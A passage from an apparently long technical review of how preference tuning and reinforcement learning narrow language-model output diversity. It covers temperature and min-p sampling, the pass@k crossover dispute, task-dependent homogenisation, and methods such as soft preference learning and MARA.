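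The advice is sensible because an early branch leaves more of the answer open. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. Ordinary sampling already draws every continuation from the model's distribution given the text so far, so a new continuation of a randomly chosen answer should be right as often, on average, as the original. Something else must have differed, such as the sampling settings or how the researchers chose which answers to cut.

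### Stories, chat and mathematics above T = 1

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant with DPO and had it write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At T = 1, the model often gave the doctor the same name and relationship to the patient. At T = 1.4, these details varied more, but the stories contained many strings that aren't words. The story mentioned earlier that ends in computer code came from this test.

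They then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 chat prompts, raising the temperature under several truncation rules until nearly all the replies were nonsensical.

| Truncation rule | Highest temperature used |
|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, k = 180 | 2.5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 4 |

Truncation, especially min-p, therefore makes much higher temperatures usable. But a high temperature under min-p doesn't bring back every alternative. If the software applies the cutoff after temperature scaling, then at T = 4 a min-p of 0.1 removes any token that was originally less than 1/10,000 as likely as the top one. An answer whose original log-probability was 14 nats below the top answer's, like the minority answer in GPT-4o's 70/30 task, would never appear.

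Slocum and colleagues compared these samplers with their own training method, which adjusts temperature at the level of whole answers. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature alone on all nine pairs, and beat every truncation rule on six. On the other three, at least one truncation rule did about as well as the specially trained model, even though anyone can change a sampling setting without retraining.

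Two diversity measures, embedding distance and a score for logical disagreement, kept rising with temperature. A third, for which GPT-4o mini rated the variety of content in groups of four replies, fell at the highest temperatures. Some of the apparent gain in embedding distance therefore probably came from scrambled text.

Raising the temperature helped more when the model could make many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions to each of 200 grade-school problems and 200 competition problems from a different DPO model. On easy and medium problems, T = 1 worked best. On the hardest problems, a higher temperature lowered the chance that a single attempt succeeded but raised the chance that at least one of many did.

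Judging from the reported margins, raising the temperature improved results on the hardest grade-school problems by about six percentage points at 128 attempts. But only a narrow range of temperatures helped, and T = 1.2 did poorly in nearly every test. Higher temperatures suit repeated attempts because failed ones waste only computing time, whereas someone who asks for a single story has to read whatever the model produces.

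### Survey answers

Raising the temperature should more easily increase variety in survey answers, because each answer is a single choice. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 13 of their opinion questions, using 100 personas per question. The mean total variation distance from the real answers fell from 0.490 at T = 0.7 to 0.479 at T = 1.0 and 0.463 at T = 1.5. When top-p varied from 0.5 to 1.0, the distance stayed between 0.482 and 0.493, with no clear trend.

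None of these changes is much larger than the variation between runs. Both sweeps included T = 1.0 with a top-p of 1.0, which gave 0.479 in one and 0.489 in the other, a difference of 0.010. Every difference in the top-p sweep is about that size or smaller. The improvement at T = 1.5 is only a little larger, although the steady trend across four temperatures makes it more believable.

The repeated calls described earlier, 50 for each pairing of a persona and a question, show why the effect was so small. The average entropy of a persona's answers was 0.145 nats at T = 1.0, out of a possible 1.61 for five options. At T = 1.5, it rose by 0.069 nats, which raised the effective number of answers from about 1.16 to 1.24. Varying the wording and the order of the options added six times as much entropy at T = 1.0.

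Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only a little variety, because most of the gaps between GPT-4o's answers were too large for it to matter. The variety it did add was useful. The match with real answers improved by 0.21 per nat of added entropy at the higher temperature, compared with 0.27 with the varied prompts.

### A model that responds to heating

Temperature has a larger effect on other models. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave open-ended questions to Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. They drew 15 answers per question and used a classifier to count how many differed in substance. When the model reasoned in English at T = 0.6, about four of the 15 answers were distinct on one benchmark. The number grew as they raised the temperature towards 2.0.

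They mainly studied a different method, in which the model reasons in another language and then answers in English. Raising the temperature did increase variety, but English reasoning needed T = 2.0 to give about as many different answers as changing the prompt to mix 15 reasoning languages gave at T = 1.0. The temperature test counted different answers without rating their quality, so it can't show how many of the extra answers were good.

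One possible reason for the contrast with GPT-4o is that a reasoning model samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before its final answer. Small differences early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion, even if the model is nearly certain of its answer by the time it gives it. When a model replies with only a survey option, its response can vary only at that one token.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee a strong response to temperature, however. Xu and Zhang also tested multiple-choice questions about cultural values, and scored the entropy of the answers from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed the score by −1.0 for Qwen3-8B, +1.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version and +3.5 for the 32-billion-parameter version. A DeepSeek model built on Llama gained 7.8. On questions about cultural knowledge, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. These comparisons stop at T =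 1.0, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged, so they show how much entropy mild sharpening had removed but not how much a higher temperature could add.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and reported that it improved both quality and diversity. Part of their evidence was Mistral 7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for plain temperature sampling, top-p at 0.9 and min-p.

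| T | Maths: plain | Maths: top-p | Maths: min-p | Science: plain | Science: top-p | Science: min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

At T = 1.5, the model kept about half of its accuracy in mathematics with min-p and almost none with the alternatives. But accuracy with min-p still fell steadily as temperature rose, and it was zero at T = 3, a temperature that Nguyen and colleagues suggest for more diversity. The science results are less impressive than they look, because guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gives 25%, and even with min-p this model scored close to that at every temperature. Min-p kept the answers readable enough to score, but the model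 had little relevant knowledge to preserve.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claimed advantages. Their most serious objections concern the human ratings. The original paper reported scores for min-p and top-p but left out those for plain sampling, which made up a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores to a table.

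The original analysis also pooled every condition into one test, including one with a top-p of 0.1, which leaves very little to sample from. Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the settings meant to give high diversity. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for multiple tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at T = 3 remained significant. Truncation should help most in that comparison, because plain sampling keeps the whole vocabulary.

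That correction is strict. If min-p had no advantage, about 0.6 of 12 tests would be significant by chance, so five significant results are more than one would expect, even allowing for the overlap between the tests. The ratings suggest that min-p sometimes helps, but they don't support the original statement that it scored higher than top-p "across all settings".

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, using complete stories, less extreme top-p values and software that applied temperature before truncation rather than after. Schaeffer and colleagues read the data as showing that min-p led in some conditions, but only at temperatures where it scored lower than it did at a cooler setting. A user who wanted the best and most varied stories would have had no reason to choose those temperatures.

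Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large sweep on GSM8K, covering nine models in base and tuned versions, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six values for each truncation rule. When they compared each sampler's best result from the same number of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a rerun with a different format gave min-p higher scores for two of 12 models. The number of settings matters because trying more of them can raise a sampler's best score by luck alone. The original comparison that used a language model as judge tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling.

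The two sides partly disagree about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare the sampling rules at the same temperature, arguing that users pick a particular value. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its best temperature. Both results can be true. Min-p's output degrades less at high temperatures, as Slocum and colleagues also found, but another rule can produce equally good text at a lower temperature.

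The GSM8K sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't settle how to recover lost variety. The human ratings of diversity are more relevant, and they show no reliable gain from min-p.

### Correcting overconfidence

Temperature has worked better for a different task, correcting the confidence a model attaches to multiple-choice answers. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Preference tuning tends to push these probabilities too high. Slocum and colleagues found that a DPO model was less well calibrated on two multiple-choice benchmarks than the model they had trained it from.

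Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to two-option questions a probability of 99% but is right only 80% of the time. Its log-odds are 4.6 nats and should be 1.4, so dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 3.3 corrects them. Raising the temperature doesn't change which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same if the software always picks the top answer.

Kadavath and colleagues applied this kind of correction to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A single temperature works well only if the model's confidence is off by a similar amount on all questions. If the same model also assigns 99% confidence to its answers on a group of easy questions and gets 99% of them right, a temperature of 3.3 would make it badly underconfident on that group. Later methods, such as the one in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie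 and colleagues, 2024), address this by varying the temperature.

A model can be well calibrated without representing a range of opinion. A calibrated model divides its probability among answers because it is unsure which one is right. In a survey simulation, the probabilities should instead reflect how many people hold each view, and people could be equally split even when the model is certain of the facts.

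### Heating only where errors are unlikely

In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the temperature only at steps where a different token is unlikely to spoil the answer. In one of their examples, a model calculating the cost of sports equipment has written "So the cleats cost". Its top choice for the next token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115. If the sampler draws 30 instead, the model continues sensibly from the wrong number and gets 105.

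They define the risk of sampling at a given point as

risk(x) = R(x) − E[ R(x, v) ]

Here x is the text so far and v is a sampled next token. R is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by always taking the most likely token after v, and 0 otherwise. If the most likely continuation is right but half of the sampled tokens lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.5.

Measuring this risk during normal use would be too slow, so Troshin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict it. They took problems that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had solved, forced the model to use likely alternative tokens at successive positions, and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The classifier learned to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations. During generation, the software takes the most likely token wherever the classifier predicts a high risk, and samples at a high temperature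 with min-p elsewhere.

They drew 25 answers per problem and measured how many different word sequences the correct ones contained. They then varied the temperature, plotted diversity against accuracy and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Problems | Top-p | Min-p | Selective heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GSM-Symbolic, with varied names and numbers | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
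| Competition pre-algebra | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The advantage over min-p was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. A simpler version that switched according to the entropy of the next-token distribution did worse than the classifier. High entropy can mean that several continuations are good, or that the model gives similar probabilities to right and wrong ones, and raising the temperature is safe only in the first case. Top-p and min-p can't distinguish the two cases either, because they rely entirely on the model's probabilities.

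The classifier needs only about 500 training problems, and one trained on pre-algebra also beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic. But each model needs its own classifier, and the training depends on answers that software can check, whereas a story has no correct ending that could be used to label which words are risky.

The diversity score also counts a reworded solution as new even if the method is the same, so the gain may be mostly in phrasing. Selective heating still uses ordinary temperature at the positions it treats as safe, so an alternative whose log-probability is 14 nats below the favourite's remains too unlikely to be sampled in practice.

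## When less variety is a gain and when it is a loss

Raising the temperature restores only part of the variety that tuning removes, but some of that variety was not useful. A base model asked for advice may reply with an unrelated list or a block of code, and making such answers rare is an improvement. Less variety is a loss when good answers disappear too, and how often that happens depends on the task.

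### Several answers gathered into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of what tuning removes is unhelpful. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, drawing five answers to each. They also tested the base model with three example exchanges in its prompt, which makes it behave more like an assistant without changing its weights. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Overlap is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common.

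| Questions | Version | Helpfulness | Overlap | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Controversial | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Controversial | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Open-ended | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Open-ended | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the base model's answers contained information that the chat model's answer lacked. Those that did were usually unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually set out both sides. One long chat answer could therefore contain the information spread across several base answers.

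*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its answers vary in the same proportions as a given population's, and Overton pluralistic if each answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning replaces some distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

This trade suits a reader who wants an overview of a debate. It doesn't help a researcher simulating a survey, where each answer has to pick one option, or someone who wants twenty different plots, since one story can't contain them all. The base model with examples gained most of the helpfulness with a smaller rise in overlap, so some of the chat model's sameness may be unnecessary. The comparison can't show how much, because the base model's answers were less helpful than the chat model's and also shorter, and longer answers tend to share more common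 words.

### Counting only usable answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* includes quality in its measure of variety. It used 108 programming problems from which the actual question was removed, leaving a description of the input and an example, so any working program was acceptable. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

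They also collected stories for 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate their quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1. Each pair of stories received the score

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Preference-tuned models produced less varied content than SFT models on measures that ignored quality, but more varied content on quality-weighted measures, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories.

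The formula weights quality heavily. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. The base model scores 0.128 and the tuned model 0.256, because doubling the quality quadruples the score, while halving the difference between the stories only halves it.

As printed, the formula for programs counts a valid program and a broken one as different from each other. If all the working programs do the same thing, the score is about 0.18 when 3 of 32 programs work and about 0.52 when 16 do. Part of the tuned models' advantage on programs could therefore come from having more working programs, even if those programs were no more varied. The formula for stories doesn't have this problem.

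Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models, by 1.31 standard deviations. The paper attributes the preference-tuned models' higher overall score to their larger number of valid programs, which outweighed the repetition.

Trading variety for a higher success rate helps when samples are few. If 10 of a base model's 100 programs work and all 10 differ, the user gets 10 different working programs. If 80 of a tuned model's 100 work but fall into 25 kinds, the user gets 25. With 10,000 samples, the base model might produce far more than 25 kinds, while the tuned model might produce no new ones. But to benefit from that variety, the user needs an easy way to discard the broken programs.

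### Errors removed and correct answers lost

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects in Olmo 3 on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured semantic diversity over all 16 answers to a prompt, then again over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. If tuning merely removed errors, the first figure would fall and the second would stay the same. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

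share = (fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

The table gives diversity scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column applies the formula to those scores.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
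| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat different shares of about 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Most of the gaps are modest and could come from averaging over more versions of the model. The MBPP figure is harder to explain, because the scores for the Think model also give a share of about 65%. The reported 38% matches the part of the loss that comes from removing errors in the Instruct model, so the two parts may have been swapped.

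On either set of figures, removing errors explains nearly all of the loss of variety on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval. An instruction to write in a given format leaves the content open, so a model can satisfy it in many ways, and tuning removed many of them. In mathematics, the base model's correct answers had less variety to lose. About 8.5 of its 16 answers to a GSM8K problem were correct, and by the Vendi score they amounted to only 1.7 different answers. The Think model gave about 15 correct answers, which amounted to 1.3 different ones.

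The HumanEval result is less reassuring than it looks. Fewer than one in five of the base model's attempts succeeded, so its score for correct programs rests on a small and probably easier set of problems. Text embeddings also miss much of a program's structure, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which show how loops, conditions and other parts fit together. On a scale where 0 means identical structure and 1 means nothing in common, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs had an average distance of 0.53. They contrast this with 0.89 for correct programs from models without SFT, but that figure is for MBPP, so part of the gap may come from the different problems.

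### Voting over repeated answers

A common way to use extra computing time is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%. The Think model, which started at 93%, gained 0.4 points. The base model had far more room to improve, and its accuracy with 16 answers was still lower than the Think model's with one.

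A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. On algebra, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and a version of RL-Zero trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt. Voting added about 7 points for the Think model and 15 for RL-Zero. Given 16 attempts, the Think model found a correct answer at least once on 68% of problems, and RL-Zero did so on 79%.

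Karouzos and colleagues link the larger gain to the second model's correct answers, which were twice as varied. But different wordings of a right answer don't help in a vote. Voting helps more when a model's errors are less consistent. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually win. If it always solves the same 40% of problems and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others, it is just as accurate on a single attempt, but voting doesn't improve its accuracy. Variety among correct answers may simply tend to occur alongside less consistent errors.

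Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a popular misconception 60% of the time. A vote over 16 answers picks the right one about a tenth of the time. On TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions, voting lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and the Instruct model's hardly changed, so models with less varied answers didn't always lose more accuracy.

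Extra attempts can also reverse the ranking of two tuned models. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% versus 81.2%) but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% versus 98.2%).

### The dispute over pass@k

Whether training narrows what a model can solve at all has become a dispute about pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

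pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, it has only a 2.5% chance. If training raises the success rate on problems the model often solves but lowers it on problems it rarely solves, the model can therefore do better on average per attempt but solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

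Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern for mathematics, code and questions about images. Models tuned with RLVR did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models they were tuned from overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but reduces the number of problems it can solve.

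A model that makes enough attempts may get the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) agree that the decline occurs but reject the conclusion drawn from it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few solutions. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from the fifth to the twentieth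 epoch raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of others went from solved to unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The second result is better evidence of new ability, because the first could partly reflect chance. A problem that the model has a 0.2% chance of solving per attempt has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some problems would move from unsolved to solved in a second test without any training.

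*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why improving a model's existing skills might let it solve new problems. A long solution is correct only if every step is. With 20 steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a complete solution is about 1%. At 95% per step, it is 36%. A model could go from almost never solving a problem to solving it often without learning any new kind of step.

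Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossovers are real. Researchers calculate pass@k for every k from the same set of answers, so errors at neighbouring values of k are correlated, and separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang compared tuned and base models on the same problems and required clear evidence that the tuned model led at some small k and trailed at some larger one. Of nine public RLVR models tested under the usual length limits, one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

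The length limits strongly affected the results. An answer cut off before it reaches a result counts as wrong, and base models' answers tend to ramble. At about 8,000 tokens, one base model had 31% of its answers cut off, compared with 12% for its tuned version, and there was no crossover. At 32,000 tokens, far fewer answers were cut off and a crossover appeared. Yang then tested four models at the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, chosen to avoid overlap with one model's training data.

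| Tuned model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

In the models that did cross, the loss came from about 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. These became unsolvable, usually because the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer. Tuning had opposite effects on two problems from a mathematics competition. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, while the tuned model, ProRL, solved one 105 times and did not solve the other. The tuned models still failed on most of the lost problems when Yang gave them up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

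Crossovers therefore do occur, but they are smaller and less general than the early plots suggested. A test that finds no crossover may have used too few problems to detect one. In one of Yang's earlier comparisons, the test had a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss with 1,000 problems, and would have needed about 8,000 for an 80% chance. In separate runs, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested the results on 3,000 new problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

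A version trained with SFT scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts. This contrasts with the earlier finding in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that pass@k got worse during SFT. Whether SFT helps or hurts probably depends on the training examples and the length of training.

Narrowing can also lower the quality of a single answer if training settles too early on a solution that merely works. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that a method designed to preserve several solutions scored 43.9% for solution quality on hard optimisation problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

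### Tasks where sameness is wanted

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that the right amount of variety depends on the request. They sort requests into eight types by which differences between responses would matter to a user.

| Type of request | Example | Useful differences |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
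| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Practical or design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The facts emphasised |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot or tone |
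| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day present | The view taken |

In a small study that left out mathematics, 22 people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs from GPT-4o differed in a meaningful way. The researchers then had language models make the same judgements, using the relevant row of the scheme as a guide. The models' judgements had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the human majority, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance.

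Adding variety everywhere does harm on questions with one correct answer. High temperatures and general requests for diverse answers produced about two different answers in five attempts at such questions, so at least one had to be wrong. Jain and colleagues also found that when they measured variety and quality according to the type of task, the tradeoff between them nearly disappeared for GPT-4o but was more noticeable for open models. The study's quality scores came from language models applying a five-point checklist, which may be too coarse to detect small losses.

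Some of what this report has called collapse is probably what users want. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a tax deadline should get the same answer tomorrow, and a company that has tested a customer-service assistant needs it to behave as it did in the tests. Tuning improves this kind of reliability. On IFEval, the Olmo 3 base model met every constraint in 45% of first attempts, and the Instruct model did so in 82%.

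The case for consistency is weaker where there are several good answers. Even then, most users see only one reply to a request for a gift idea, so a model that always suggests the same good present would satisfy each of them. The annotators in the study by Jain and colleagues judged whether answers differed but did not say whether they wanted different answers, so the study can't show how much variety users would choose.

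### Better stories of fewer kinds

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues found a large gain in quality and a large loss of variety. GPT-4.1 mini compared stories from each version of Olmo 3 with the base model's stories for the same prompts.

| Version | Wins against base | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | n/a | 0.54 |
| Instruct after SFT | 93.1% | 0.28 |
| Instruct, finished | 97.3% | 0.20 |
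| Think after SFT | 96.8% | 0.24 |
| Think, finished | 97.3% | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, general rewards | 53.6% | 0.52 |

SFT produced most of the gain in win rate and most of the loss in variety. The later stages removed more variety and raised the win rate only slightly, but it was already above 90%, so the comparison left little room to show further improvement. The comparison also sets a low standard, because D K and Hatzel found the stories from the same family's base models incoherent. And a judge who sees one story from each model can't tell that the tuned model keeps producing much the same story.

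Better summaries don't come with a fixed loss of variety. On one set of news articles, the Instruct model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 20% after SFT to 95% at the end of training, while semantic diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.07. News summaries should resemble one another, so the gain in quality seems worth the lost variety. On Reddit posts, however, the finished Instruct model was more varied than Think (0.21 vs. 0.16) and, judged in the same way, had a much higher win rate (78% vs. 38%).

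### Writers who share an assistant

A tuned model's lack of variety can carry over into what people write with its help. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, its tuned successor. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the similarity came mainly from the passages the model supplied.

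Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied ideas rather than wording in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They randomly assigned about 300 people to write a very short story with no help, with one idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Other people rated the stories without knowing how they had been written. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas were rated about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories written without help, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without them.

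Two smaller experiments had similar results. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people generate ideas with ChatGPT and with a deck of cards designed to prompt creative thinking. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles. The change was mostly in that direction, which an overall similarity score would not show.

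Of these experiments, only Padmakumar and He's compared a base model with a tuned one, so only theirs bears directly on tuning. In the others, any shared source of suggestions, tuned or not, might have made people's work more alike.

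## Trials of ways to keep variety without losing quality

Trying to restore lost variety also tests what caused the loss. If the KL penalty concentrates a model's answers, changing the penalty should spread them out, and if narrow example answers caused the loss, limiting their influence should help. But a method can work without addressing the cause. Raising the temperature, for example, flattens a peaked distribution whatever made it peaked.

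### Giving entropy its own weight

In the usual objective for preference tuning, β sets both the size of the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give these separate weights in a method called soft preference learning, which tunes the model to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, and α is its weight. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over those answers, so it grows when the tuned model writes text that the reference model would rarely produce. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. The optimum is

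π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y) / α )

which is the ordinary optimum at a sequence-level temperature of α/β. The table shows the resulting odds between two answers that are equally probable under the reference model, with β = 0.1.

| α | Sequence-level temperature | Odds if 80% of raters prefer one | Odds if 55% prefer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | about 1,050,000 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
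| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Doubling α therefore lets both options appear fairly often when raters are almost evenly split, but an opinion held by one rater in five remains very rare. As α rises, details about which raters have only weak preferences, such as a character's name, should regain variety long before minority views do. Setting α to 1 reproduces the raters' split, but Slocum and colleagues got their best results with values between 1 and the setting equivalent to ordinary DPO, possibly because raters sometimes disagree by mistake.

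They used this method to train the 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant from their temperature experiments, at sequence-level temperatures from 1 to 11. They judged quality by an automatic comparison with GPT-4's answers to 500 mostly technical requests, by a reward model's scores, and by how probable the answers were under the reference model. Quality fell as variety rose, but more slowly than in a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, and even the highest setting did not produce mostly nonsense. In the stories about a doctor and a relative, a sequence-level temperature of 2 varied the names and relationships about as much as raising the ordinary sampling temperature to 1.4, with far fewer strings that aren't words. The stories still had flaws, and one of the published samples mentions someone called Brenden without making clear who he is.

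The method helped most when the model could make many attempts at a hard problem. With 128 attempts at the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, it did 10 percentage points better than ordinary DPO and 4 points better than heated DPO. It needed 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128, and 106 to match heated DPO's. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO was still the best choice. The hard group contains only those problems, out of 200, that another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, so a 4-point lead may reflect only a few problems.

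Soft preference learning also corrected overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. As the sequence-level temperature rose, the models' probabilities matched their accuracy more closely, and eventually the match was closer than it had been before preference tuning. Accuracy stayed about the same.

These results fit the theory that the KL penalty concentrates answers, but they also fit other explanations. The formula for the optimum flattens the reference model's own probabilities as well as the effect of the reward, so the method would add variety even if SFT had caused all of the lost variety. It is also unclear why the output stayed readable, since an exact sequence-level temperature of 10 should produce a lot of gibberish. One possible reason is that training compares only finished answers from the preference data, so it never directly makes gibberish more likely.

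### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual penalty and change the rewards. Two answers y and z have the same probability in the optimum when

r(y) − r(z) = β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

so an answer that is rare under the reference model needs a higher reward to become as common as the other. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), supplies the difference:

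1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the usual scorer gives each one a reward.
2. The software picks out the good answers, for example those that pass a test.
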